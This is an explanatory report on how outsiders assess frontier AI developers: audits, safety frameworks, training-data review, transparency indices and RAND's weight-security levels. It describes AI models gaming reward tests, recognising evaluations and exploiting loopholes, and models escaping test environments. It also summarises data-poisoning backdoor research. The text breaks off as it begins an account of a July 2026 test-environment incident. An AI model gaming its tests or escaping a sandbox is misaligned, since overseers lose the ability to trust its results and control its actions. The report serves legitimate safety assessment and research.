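# How Frontier AI Developers' Safety and Security Practices Are Assessed

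## What is being judged when outsiders assess a frontier AI developer?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders judge how well each company manages the risks of its own work, chiefly that someone will misuse a model, that a model will behave in a way nobody intended, or that an intruder will steal a model. The assessors include nonprofit research groups, government institutes, academics and, more recently, consulting firms. Much of their work is still testing models, but they increasingly examine the companies as well. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that in September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator who would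 assess their safety practices.

### From raw data to a released model

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. The stages overlap, but a model goes through them in roughly the following order.

To build a model, developers and data workers first collect text, images and audio, much of it from the internet. They then remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and label examples. Choices in this data pipeline can affect safety long before there is a model to test, because developers can remove documents that contain dangerous knowledge.

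In pre-training, the developer runs this data through a large neural network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the network makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the numbers that set the strength of its connections, known as the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filters and account checks that the developer puts around its own product.

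Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct. They typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. One project therefore produces many saved versions, or checkpoints, which can behave differently.

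OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, while its product ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Some components are safeguards, which are measures that reduce the chance or the harm of misuse, theft or unintended behaviour. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon and the access controls around the weights.

Deployment makes the system available for use, often to the company's own staff first. This internal deployment can happen well before the public hears of a model, and some models are never released. When the company does release one, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran, the risks it found and its safeguards. After release, the company monitors how people use the system and keeps changing it.

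Deployment gates are the points on this path where someone must decide whether to continue. They may come before further training, internal use or release. Many leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that ties these decisions to capability thresholds. These thresholds are stated levels of dangerous ability at which the company must act. For example, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment once a model reaches a "High" level, and during development once it reaches a "Critical" level, according to the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by the evaluation nonprofit METR.

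### Capability, readiness and conduct

People who ask whether a developer is "safe" may mean quite different things, and evidence that settles one question often leaves the others open.

Capability assessment measures what a model can do. Evaluators give it tasks in fields such as hacking or biology and analyse the responses. Many also look for troubling tendencies, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for. A high score on a hacking test indicates how much protection the model needs and doesn't reflect well or badly on the company.

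In a readiness assessment, the assessor checks whether the company has that protection in place. This means comparing the safeguards with the model's capabilities, for instance by trying to get past a filter or judging whether a skilled thief could reach the weights. Safeguards that suffice for one model may be too weak for its successor. Developers also have to judge readiness when capability tests are inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though nobody had shown that the models could do so.

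In an organisational assessment, outsiders check whether the company does what it says, which they cannot learn by testing the model. They examine whether staff ran the tests that the framework requires, who can stop a release, who can overrule that person, and whether an employee can report a problem without losing their job.

A developer can do well on one part of an assessment and less well on another. The expert panel for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of leading developers published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, ranked OpenAI first of nine companies on risk assessment. OpenAI had a broader suite of evaluations and used a varied set of external testers. But the index also recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that helps apply the company's framework, and that it evaluate the risks of internal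 deployment before broad internal use rather than after. OpenAI therefore looked strong at finding out what its models can do but weaker in its rules for acting on the findings.

### Evaluation, rating, review and audit

Writers in this field use "assessment", "evaluation" and "verification" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them most carefully. It is a proposal by nearly fifty researchers, several of whom have some stake in it because they work for organisations that assess AI models. It uses "assessment" as the umbrella term. "Evaluation" is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. "Verification" is narrower and means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power a company used in training.

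"Rating" and "review" have less settled meanings, but usage is fairly consistent. A rating places several companies on a common scale, mostly from public evidence. The Future of Life Institute uses 37 indicators and supplements public documents with a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies returned. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the companies' published policies, not whether the companies follow them. In a review, an outside expert reads the company's own analysis and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A safety case suits review because it is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

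An audit goes further. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims so that others can rely on the result. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor must be a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. They wrote that full auditing in this sense did not exist as of December 2025. However, they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, a proposed scale of how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. This suggests that there is still no clear line between a thorough review and a modest audit.

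All the leading developers evaluate their own models. Their staff know the systems and can see everything, but they also work for an employer that wants to release models. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. Even without such pressure, close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts. Third-party assessors bring distance and often specialist knowledge. Government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States have found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed. But most outside assessors still have little more access than an ordinary customer. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this by working inside the company, with access to its internal systems and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic announced what NPR calls the field's first such partnership, with the consulting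 firm Accenture.

### The two tasks of an auditor

Suppose a company says that a filter screens every request to its models for signs of biological weapons work. An auditor's first job is to verify the claim by checking details such as whether the filter runs on every product, including versions built for particular customers, and whether it was on during the tests reported in the system card.

Even if the claim is true, the auditor must still judge whether such a filter is good enough, and that requires a standard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use the company's own policies, applicable law and industry best practice, because verification alone rewards companies for promising little. If a developer says only that it "thought about safety" before a launch, an auditor can easily confirm the claim, but the confirmation would tell the public almost nothing.

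Two auditors who judge a company's practice against a law or a precise company rule should reach much the same verdict. Industry best practice in frontier AI is new and changes from year to year, so auditors who use it as the standard have to rely more on their own view of what a careful company would do. If an audit report separates "the company did what it said" from "what it did was adequate", readers can see which kind of judgement they are relying on.

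### Why assessors moved from the model to the company

Much early safety testing took place shortly before a model's release, on the assumption that the danger to the public began then. But a model that is never released can still cause serious harm. An intruder may copy its weights from the developer's training servers. Employees may give it wide permissions on internal systems, where a mistake or a misaligned action can do damage. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier developers. NPR reports that Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly or in ways their developers had not expected.

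A correct finding about one part can also mislead about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an assessor treats a part or a simplified version of a system or organisation as enough to judge the risk of the whole. They describe four ways this happens.

- **Portfolio blindness.** Developers run many models at once, among them research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor may rightly find the flagship well controlled and miss a riskier system next to it.
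- **Configuration drift.** The company enables a new tool, relaxes a filter or routes some users to a different model. The weights stay the same, but last month's test no longer describes what people are using.
- **Safe components, unsafe assembly.** A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to harm when software links many of its actions into a long task. The error can also run the other way, since strong controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the risk low.
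- **Boundary mismatch.** A company protects its public interface well and its weight storage badly. A thief who takes the weights leaves the public safeguards behind.

Their remedy is to examine three aspects of a developer together: its models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who decides what and under which incentives. Hardware is included because large training runs and internal deployments use computing power even when nobody announces them. If a company cannot account for its chips, it may not fully understand its own activities, or it may be hiding some of them.

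The case for this wider view is based more on examples and reasoning about how AI companies work than on a count of audits that went wrong. It is still persuasive, and it is stronger because model tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before deployment. When test results are less reliable, the quality of the company's other precautions matters more.

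Model tests are still necessary. A company with excellent committees can approve a dangerous model if nobody has measured what it can do. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that evaluation results remain among the best evidence available. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that third-party assessors still concentrated on models and paid comparatively little attention to governance or safety culture.

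### From the first frameworks to the Seoul commitments

To assess a company, outsiders need standards to hold it to, and few existed for frontier AI developers before 2023. That year, METR introduced the idea of a policy that sets in advance what a developer will do if its models become dangerous. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework by the end of the year.

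Governments then turned a practice of a few companies into a shared promise. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, which include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

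The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers capability, readiness and conduct. Companies are to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, considering both what a model can do and how well their mitigations work. They are to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below those thresholds. They are also to assign responsibilities and resources for keeping these commitments, and to explain how outsiders take part, if at all, in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the company's framework and the company's adherence to it.

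The commitments are voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", and may withhold information that is commercially sensitive or whose release would increase risk. The commitments affected assessment mainly by producing documents that outsiders could read, compare and quote back to the companies.

Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. They vary a good deal, and only nine set capability thresholds. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Inflection AI among the signatories without a framework. The total was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu (2026) gathered the public versions of every framework in *Silent Revision*. By then the European Union and California had given such documents legal force.

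Developers keep revising their safety frameworks. Zhu followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. By a strict count, the developers' own accounts of the revisions did not identify 64% of the material changes. These exact percentages call for some caution, because a language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the material independently. A company can drop the commitments it would have broken and keep the rest, and an assessor who checks only the latest version will then report full compliance.

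## How do reviewers assess the data that goes into a model?

Very few outsiders can see the data that a frontier developer collects and prepares for training, so reviewers usually have to rely on the company's own descriptions and on researchers' experiments with smaller models.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, describes good data stewardship as ensuring the quality, provenance, integrity and lawful use of data, with clear documentation and control over access. Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has handled it since. Integrity means nobody has altered the data without permission. A company could do all of this well and still train a model on detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus, so a safety reviewer also has to ask what the data contains.

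### Quality for capability and quality for safety

Safety reviewers want to know whether the data contains dangerous knowledge, hidden manipulation or the answers to later tests, and whether the examples teach behaviour that the company would accept in a released product. Engineers usually judge data by how well a model performs after training on it, so they want text that is accurate, varied and free of spam.

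Developers' aims in filtering training data can conflict. A careful virology paper is excellent data for a biology assistant, but a safety team may want to remove it. Manipulated documents may be so rare that they have no visible effect on performance, which gives engineers little reason to look for them. When a developer says that it "filtered for quality", a reviewer should ask which kind of quality it meant.

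### Sourcing and provenance

Training data comes from public datasets, web crawlers, the developer's own users, licensing deals, paid human writers and other AI models. A reviewer would ask which of these sources the developer used, on what terms, and who could have changed the data before or after the developer collected it.

The best evidence is a record that links each batch of documents to its source, collection date and licence. Checksums, short codes computed from a file, show whether the file has changed since. Access logs show who could have changed it. Companies rarely publish any of this, and their public documents tend to name only broad categories such as web pages and licensed data.

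Who could have changed the data matters because of data poisoning, in which an attacker slips manipulated documents into a training set. The attacker often aims to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular trigger and then does what the attacker wanted. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. This was reassuring, because 0.1% of a large model's training data is far more text than most attackers could plant.

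Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (essentially a model's weights). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the team ran every set-up three times. The larger models received proportionally more clean text, as is normal practice. The researchers chose a fairly harmless backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input.

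The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, the word fragments a model processes. A developer could truthfully report that more than 99.999% of its data was clean and still have a model with a working backdoor.

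The study leaves open how dangerous this would be in practice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. More complicated behaviour may also require more documents. The study therefore does not show that 250 web pages are enough to take control of a commercial chatbot.

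But the result does make percentages poor assurance. Reviewers can learn more by asking how many documents a single outsider could have placed in the training set, how the company searches for such documents, and whether it checks the finished model for backdoors. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger.

### Deduplication and filtering

Developers remove duplicate text (deduplication) mainly to save computing power and improve performance, but it can also affect safety. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, removing copies could weaken a crude attack, although documents with different wording would get through. A reviewer would ask how similar two texts must be for the software to treat them as duplicates, and would want to see the software's settings and the number of documents it removed. Public documents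 may mention deduplication but seldom give these details.

Safety filtering removes material because of what a model might learn from it. A reviewer would ask what the company tried to remove, how much it removed, how often the filter made mistakes, and whether the finished model lacks the knowledge the filter was meant to keep out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows what good answers look like. The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on unfiltered text and others on text without material related to biological threats.

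Their filter had two stages. Software first checked every document against a list of technical terms. Documents with at least two of these terms then went to a small language model, which estimated whether the content was really a concern. Nearly 92% of the main training documents passed the first check and needed no further review. The second stage took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word list caught, about 8% of the total.

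The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, scoring no better than chance in one format, and the team saw no loss on unrelated tests. The researchers then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing defences added after pre-training. This resistance is especially important for models whose weights are public, because anyone can train them further.

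However, when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could use it. A model with web search might therefore recover much of what the filter removed. The researchers also tried circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. It helped when the passage was supplied, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

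The experiment also used small models that had not been trained as chat assistants, and its questions covered fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A developer of a much larger model could not cite the result as proof that its own filter works.

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Other teams removed toxic text and sometimes ended up with models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to resist it. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a filter has a better chance of keeping them out. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it gives reviewers a good reason to ask for separate evidence on each kind of content.

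Reviewers should also check how the company measured success. The biology test in this study had four answer choices per question, so random guessing would score 25%, but always picking the longest choice scored 46%. The researchers had to drop questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, because otherwise they might have mistaken good guessing for dangerous knowledge.

By August 2025, several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pre-training data. According to a study O'Brien and colleagues published that month, none had given precise details of what it had filtered, how, how much, or how it had checked the result, so readers had no way to judge the filters.

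### Human labels, synthetic data and reinforcement learning

In post-training, companies pay people to write example answers or choose the better of two outputs. A reviewer would ask who these people are, what instructions they received and how often they disagree. The instructions are especially useful because they show how the company distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones. A reviewer could also relabel a sample and compare the results with the original labels. Developers rarely publish the full instructions or disagreement rates.

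Outside contractors often supply this data, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate them, though researchers know less about how practical that would be. The team also tested poisoning at this stage by training an existing 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned models performed about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard tests.

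Synthetic data is training data that an AI model generates. Reviewers need to know which model produced it, for what purpose, and who checked it, because a model trained on it can pick up the generating model's errors and tendencies. Companies may say that they use synthetic data and why, but the stated purpose is weak evidence of how the data affected the trained model.

To know what synthetic data has done to a model, a reviewer needs test results from before and after its use. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers had a commercial model rewrite biology papers with false information, hoping that training on these versions would suppress dangerous knowledge further than filtering alone. It brought no convincing improvement, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts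 in the questions.

In reinforcement learning, the data also includes tasks for the model to attempt and graders that score the attempts. A grader may be a person, another model or a program. For coding tasks it is often a set of automatic tests. If a model can pass by tampering with the tests, or by writing code that handles only the tested cases, training will reward it for doing so.

A reviewer would want a sample of the tasks, the grader's code, and figures on how often human experts disagree with the grader's scores. The company should also have a record of tasks it withdrew after a model found a loophole. The tasks and graders are probably the least visible part of the pipeline, and they are becoming more important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning and less on text from the internet.

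### Keeping test problems out of training

Developers need to keep test problems out of their training data. Otherwise, a model may score well because it was trained on the answers. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen by accident, since many tests are public and web crawlers collect them when they gather text for training.

To check whether a model was trained on test material, a reviewer would ask how the company searched its training data for that material, and whether the search could find reworded copies as well as exact ones. The company could report the share of each test that overlaps with the training data, and the model's score on the remaining problems. It could also keep some test problems private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined thirteen companies and found that none adequately disclosed the overlap.

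SWE-bench Verified shows that much can go wrong even with a prominent test. OpenAI published this set of 500 real software problems from public code projects in August 2024 as an improved version of an older set. It became a standard measure of how well models write software. OpenAI also considers progress in this area when it applies its own safety framework. The company stopped using the test in February 2026 and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

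OpenAI gave two reasons. It had audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found contamination, meaning that frontier models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which it compared to giving students the questions and answers before an exam.

The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because models found them hard. OpenAI did not check the rest of the test in this audit, and the figure is equivalent to about 16% of the full set. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome because it created the test and competes on it. But others have reached a similar view. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

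OpenAI recommended that developers move to another test, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. It warned that such flaws can distort safety cases and research priorities. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence about the test itself before relying on any score.

These errors can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A test that rejects correct answers understates a model's ability, so the company may wrongly conclude that the model is below a capability threshold. Contamination can inflate a model's score, which might lead to unnecessary caution on a test of hacking skill but could make an unsafe model look safe on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

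### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

Academics at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on openness since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company earns a point for each one it discloses enough about. In the 2025 edition, two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by nearly ten points on average.

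Twenty of the indicators concern data, and Wan and colleagues divide them into three groups.

- **Acquisition (12 indicators).** The researchers look for the five largest sources of each type of data, how users learn that the company trains on their data, what instructions data workers receive, and how the company pays them.
- **Processing (3 indicators).** The company must say which methods it uses to clean or filter data, why it uses them, and how they work.
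- **Properties (5 indicators).** These cover the amount of data, its languages and subjects, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could reproduce it.

The companies averaged 40.69 points out of 100. They were especially secretive about what goes into a model, averaging 9.2 points on the 34 "upstream" indicators, which cover data, computing power and other inputs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned no more than three of the 34, so none can have earned more than three of the twenty points for data. Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM scored 95 overall and earned all 34 upstream points.

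The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the two years' scores are not directly comparable. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, left only nine unchanged, and deliberately made several harder to satisfy. They also added companies that scored poorly. Stanford HAI reports the fall as a sign that AI companies became less transparent, which is probably true of some. A clearer warning sign is that 30% of the companies Wan and colleagues contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

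Even a perfect score for data would be limited evidence of safety. Most of the twenty indicators concern where data came from, who produced it and on what terms. The three on processing come closest to safety filtering, but a company can earn those points by describing a filter that works badly. A separate indicator covers whether mitigations are effective, but only those added in post-training. None of the upstream indicators covers how a company checks its reinforcement-learning graders.

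Focusing on the five largest sources is reasonable for a public index, since companies are more likely to answer a short question. But it is of little use for detecting poisoning, because a few hundred documents may be enough to poison a model. A company can also earn some points without supplying the information, for example by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. The scores are a better measure of how much companies explain than of how safe their data is.

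The index is still a useful starting point for outsiders, partly because other assessments cover data so little. For example, none of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index grades the training-data pipeline, so a company's overall grade in that index barely reflects how carefully it prepares its data.

### Disclosure laws and government guidance

The European Union and California require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template covers public datasets, licensed data, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. Larger companies must list the top 10% of the internet domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content collected. Companies must also describe how they respect copyright holders'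 objections and remove illegal content.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover matters such as the sources or owners of the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, how the developer cleaned or modified it, and whether they used synthetic data.

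Both laws mainly help people who want to know whether a company used their work or personal information. The required summaries may also show that a company filters its data, but neither law requires the company to publish the filter's error rate or show that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. A list of domains would not show that an attacker had edited one of the websites. Knowing the sources can help a reviewer decide where to look for problems, but the summaries alone cannot establish that the data is safe.

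Guidance from US security agencies deals more directly with tampering. In May 2025, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It warns about risks in the data supply chain, maliciously altered data, and data that gradually stops matching the conditions a system operates in. Its recommendations include tracking provenance, using checksums and digital signatures, and controlling access.

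A reviewer could turn this guidance into a checklist. For example, the reviewer might pick a file at random and ask the company to prove that nobody has changed it since it was collected. But the guidance is voluntary and doesn't require companies to publish anything. It is also mostly about protecting data, and a file with a valid digital signature may have contained poisoned or dangerous text from the start.

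### The case for confidentiality

Developers have some good reasons to keep details of their data private. The choice and mixture of sources can be a competitive advantage, and licensing contracts may forbid disclosure. A precise description of a safety filter could help an attacker write documents that pass it. A list of the removed documents would be even riskier, because it would direct people with bad intentions to harmful material. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but held back the filtered data for a similar reason.

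Companies also have self-interested reasons not to disclose their data sources. A detailed list could help copyright owners who want to sue, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion in 2025. Some companies' reasons for not taking part in the transparency index are hard to accept. One told Wan and colleagues that this sort of openness doesn't suit firms that sell mainly to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers.

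IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal. A frontier company may have more to lose from disclosing as much, since IBM was not competing to have the most capable model. But much of the information that matters for safety would reveal few commercial secrets. A developer could publish the categories it filters, the share of documents it removes, the filter's error rates and the overlap between training and test data, while keeping the documents private.

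Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access that covers training processes. A few members of the audit team could examine the most sensitive records at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system might summarize or analyze it for the auditors. An auditor with this access could run the data filter on a fresh sample of documents and have independent experts count its mistakes.

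## How do reviewers assess computing infrastructure and security?

A developer's servers store a model's weights, which encode what the model learned from its training data. Reviewers therefore need to know who can access those servers. Companies now also run AI agents on them, so reviewers need to know what the models can access too.

### What needs protection, and from whom

The weights are the most obvious target because stealing them avoids the cost of training. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but a thief could run a stolen model of that kind for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to guard than many secrets, because they take up terabytes, which makes a copy hard to move unnoticed, and most uses of a model don't require anyone to read them in full.

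Training code and research methods are harder to protect. This knowledge is held in source code, documents, experimental systems and people's memories, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, and an employee can reveal some of it in a short conversation. Much training data is already public, so tampering is often a bigger concern than theft.

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks. Developers usually test agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should keep the model's actions from affecting anything else. Other agents do everyday work inside the company and have accounts and permissions, like employees. A reviewer would want to know what each of these agents can read, change or delete.

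Possible attackers include criminals, foreign states and the company's own staff. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. A developer also has to guard against its own models, which may break out of a test environment or misuse their permissions without a human attacker. RAND's 2024 report covered only the theft of weights, so it largely left out this problem.

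### RAND's five security levels

RAND wanted companies and policymakers to have a common way to discuss how secure a developer is. Its team interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees. The experts estimated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker. The team then defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

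| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products, multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate attempts | Weights only on servers, encryption during transfer, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Few people with access to the weights, software that makes copying harder, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
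| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. A company at SL2 may still be poorly protected against its own employees, since RAND did not count insiders among the attackers at that level. RAND judged that no company could yet achieve SL5 and expected this to require help from national security agencies.

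The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. One co-author of the report, Dan Lahav, is the chief executive of Irregular, according to the company's web page about the report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular tests the security of AI systems and could benefit if developers adopt demanding standards, although many people with no such stake also contributed to the scale.

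Other researchers have since built on the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first attempt to turn the highest level into requirements for AI data centres. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies RAND's approach to research know-how, and sets out 44 methods of attack and five "insight security levels". In another report, RAND examined how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors get companies to follow security standards. It concluded that this takes capable institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance and a means of enforcement. RAND's five-level scale supplies only the requirements, so a company can adopt it without anyone checking the company's claims.

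Outsiders can't easily tell what security level each developer has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker noted that no public source gives these levels and could offer only a personal estimate.

The security information that developers publish is hard to compare. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had activated its own "ASL-3" security standard, mainly to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. Unlike RAND's similarly named SL3, which covers insiders, Anthropic's standard excludes sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended RAND levels for particular capability thresholds. These recommendations show how much security the company thinks it will need, but not how much it has. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described tighter controls on the company's weights and research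 systems without placing them on RAND's scale.

### Checklists, simulated attacks and design reviews

The simplest way to assess security is to compare a company's controls with a published list. RAND's security levels incorporate several such standards. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information, and SL4 includes the "High" standard of FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. Certification makes companies easier to compare and forces them to cover the basics.

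An assessor using a checklist can confirm that two people must approve access to the weights, but may never learn of a forgotten second copy on a less secure server. RAND lists such copies and badly configured controls among the ways attackers get around good security. Meeting official requirements may also not be enough to keep out a state. RAND noted that several foreign agencies can penetrate US critical infrastructure despite the requirements that apply to it.

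In penetration testing, experts try to break into a developer's systems. RAND calls for more extensive testing at each higher security level (SL). SL2 requires outside reviews. At SL3, the company should give an elite external team substantial funding and access to its designs and code, and let the team test what an insider could do. SL4 adds attempts to steal the model weights and testers with experience of intelligence agencies.

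A successful break-in is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed attempt shows only that one team couldn't get in with the time, money and access it had. State hackers may know of flaws that nobody else has found, and they can reuse expensive tools from earlier operations. Readers of the results should therefore ask what the testers could spend, what access they started with and which systems the company told them not to test.

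Design review can find weaknesses that no attacker has yet exploited. Experts study a system's plans, count the ways to reach the weights and ask what would happen if one protection failed. The points where an attacker can interact with a system make up its attack surface, which should be as small as possible. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who thinks that when an attacker is persistent, the attack surface itself is the weakness and any particular bug is "just a detail".

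The reviewers assess the system as designed, but engineers keep changing it. In its technical report on the events of July 2026, OpenAI noted that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can create security gaps, and concluded that companies should test their protections continuously. An annual design review or penetration test would miss a gap that opened the following month.

A lack of known breaches is also weak evidence of good security. RAND found that most intrusions by advanced groups, such as state hackers, go undiscovered for years.

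Most public assessments can't use any of these methods. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its index cannot assess companies' cybersecurity investments to protect model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. The index instead covers how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. Whether a model can hack other people's systems reveals little about how well the developer protects its own. A company could therefore earn a good overall grade even if its weights are poorly protected.

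Disclosing spending would only partly fill the gap, since a company can spend heavily on the wrong protections. Developers have good reason to keep some details secret, and RAND's SL4 measures include treating details of the weight security system as sensitive. A company could still say who tested its security, when, against which class of attacker, and whether it fixed the problems they found. Regulators may be able to ask for more, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act.

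### The test-environment failures of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit flaws in software. To see the models' full ability, it ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

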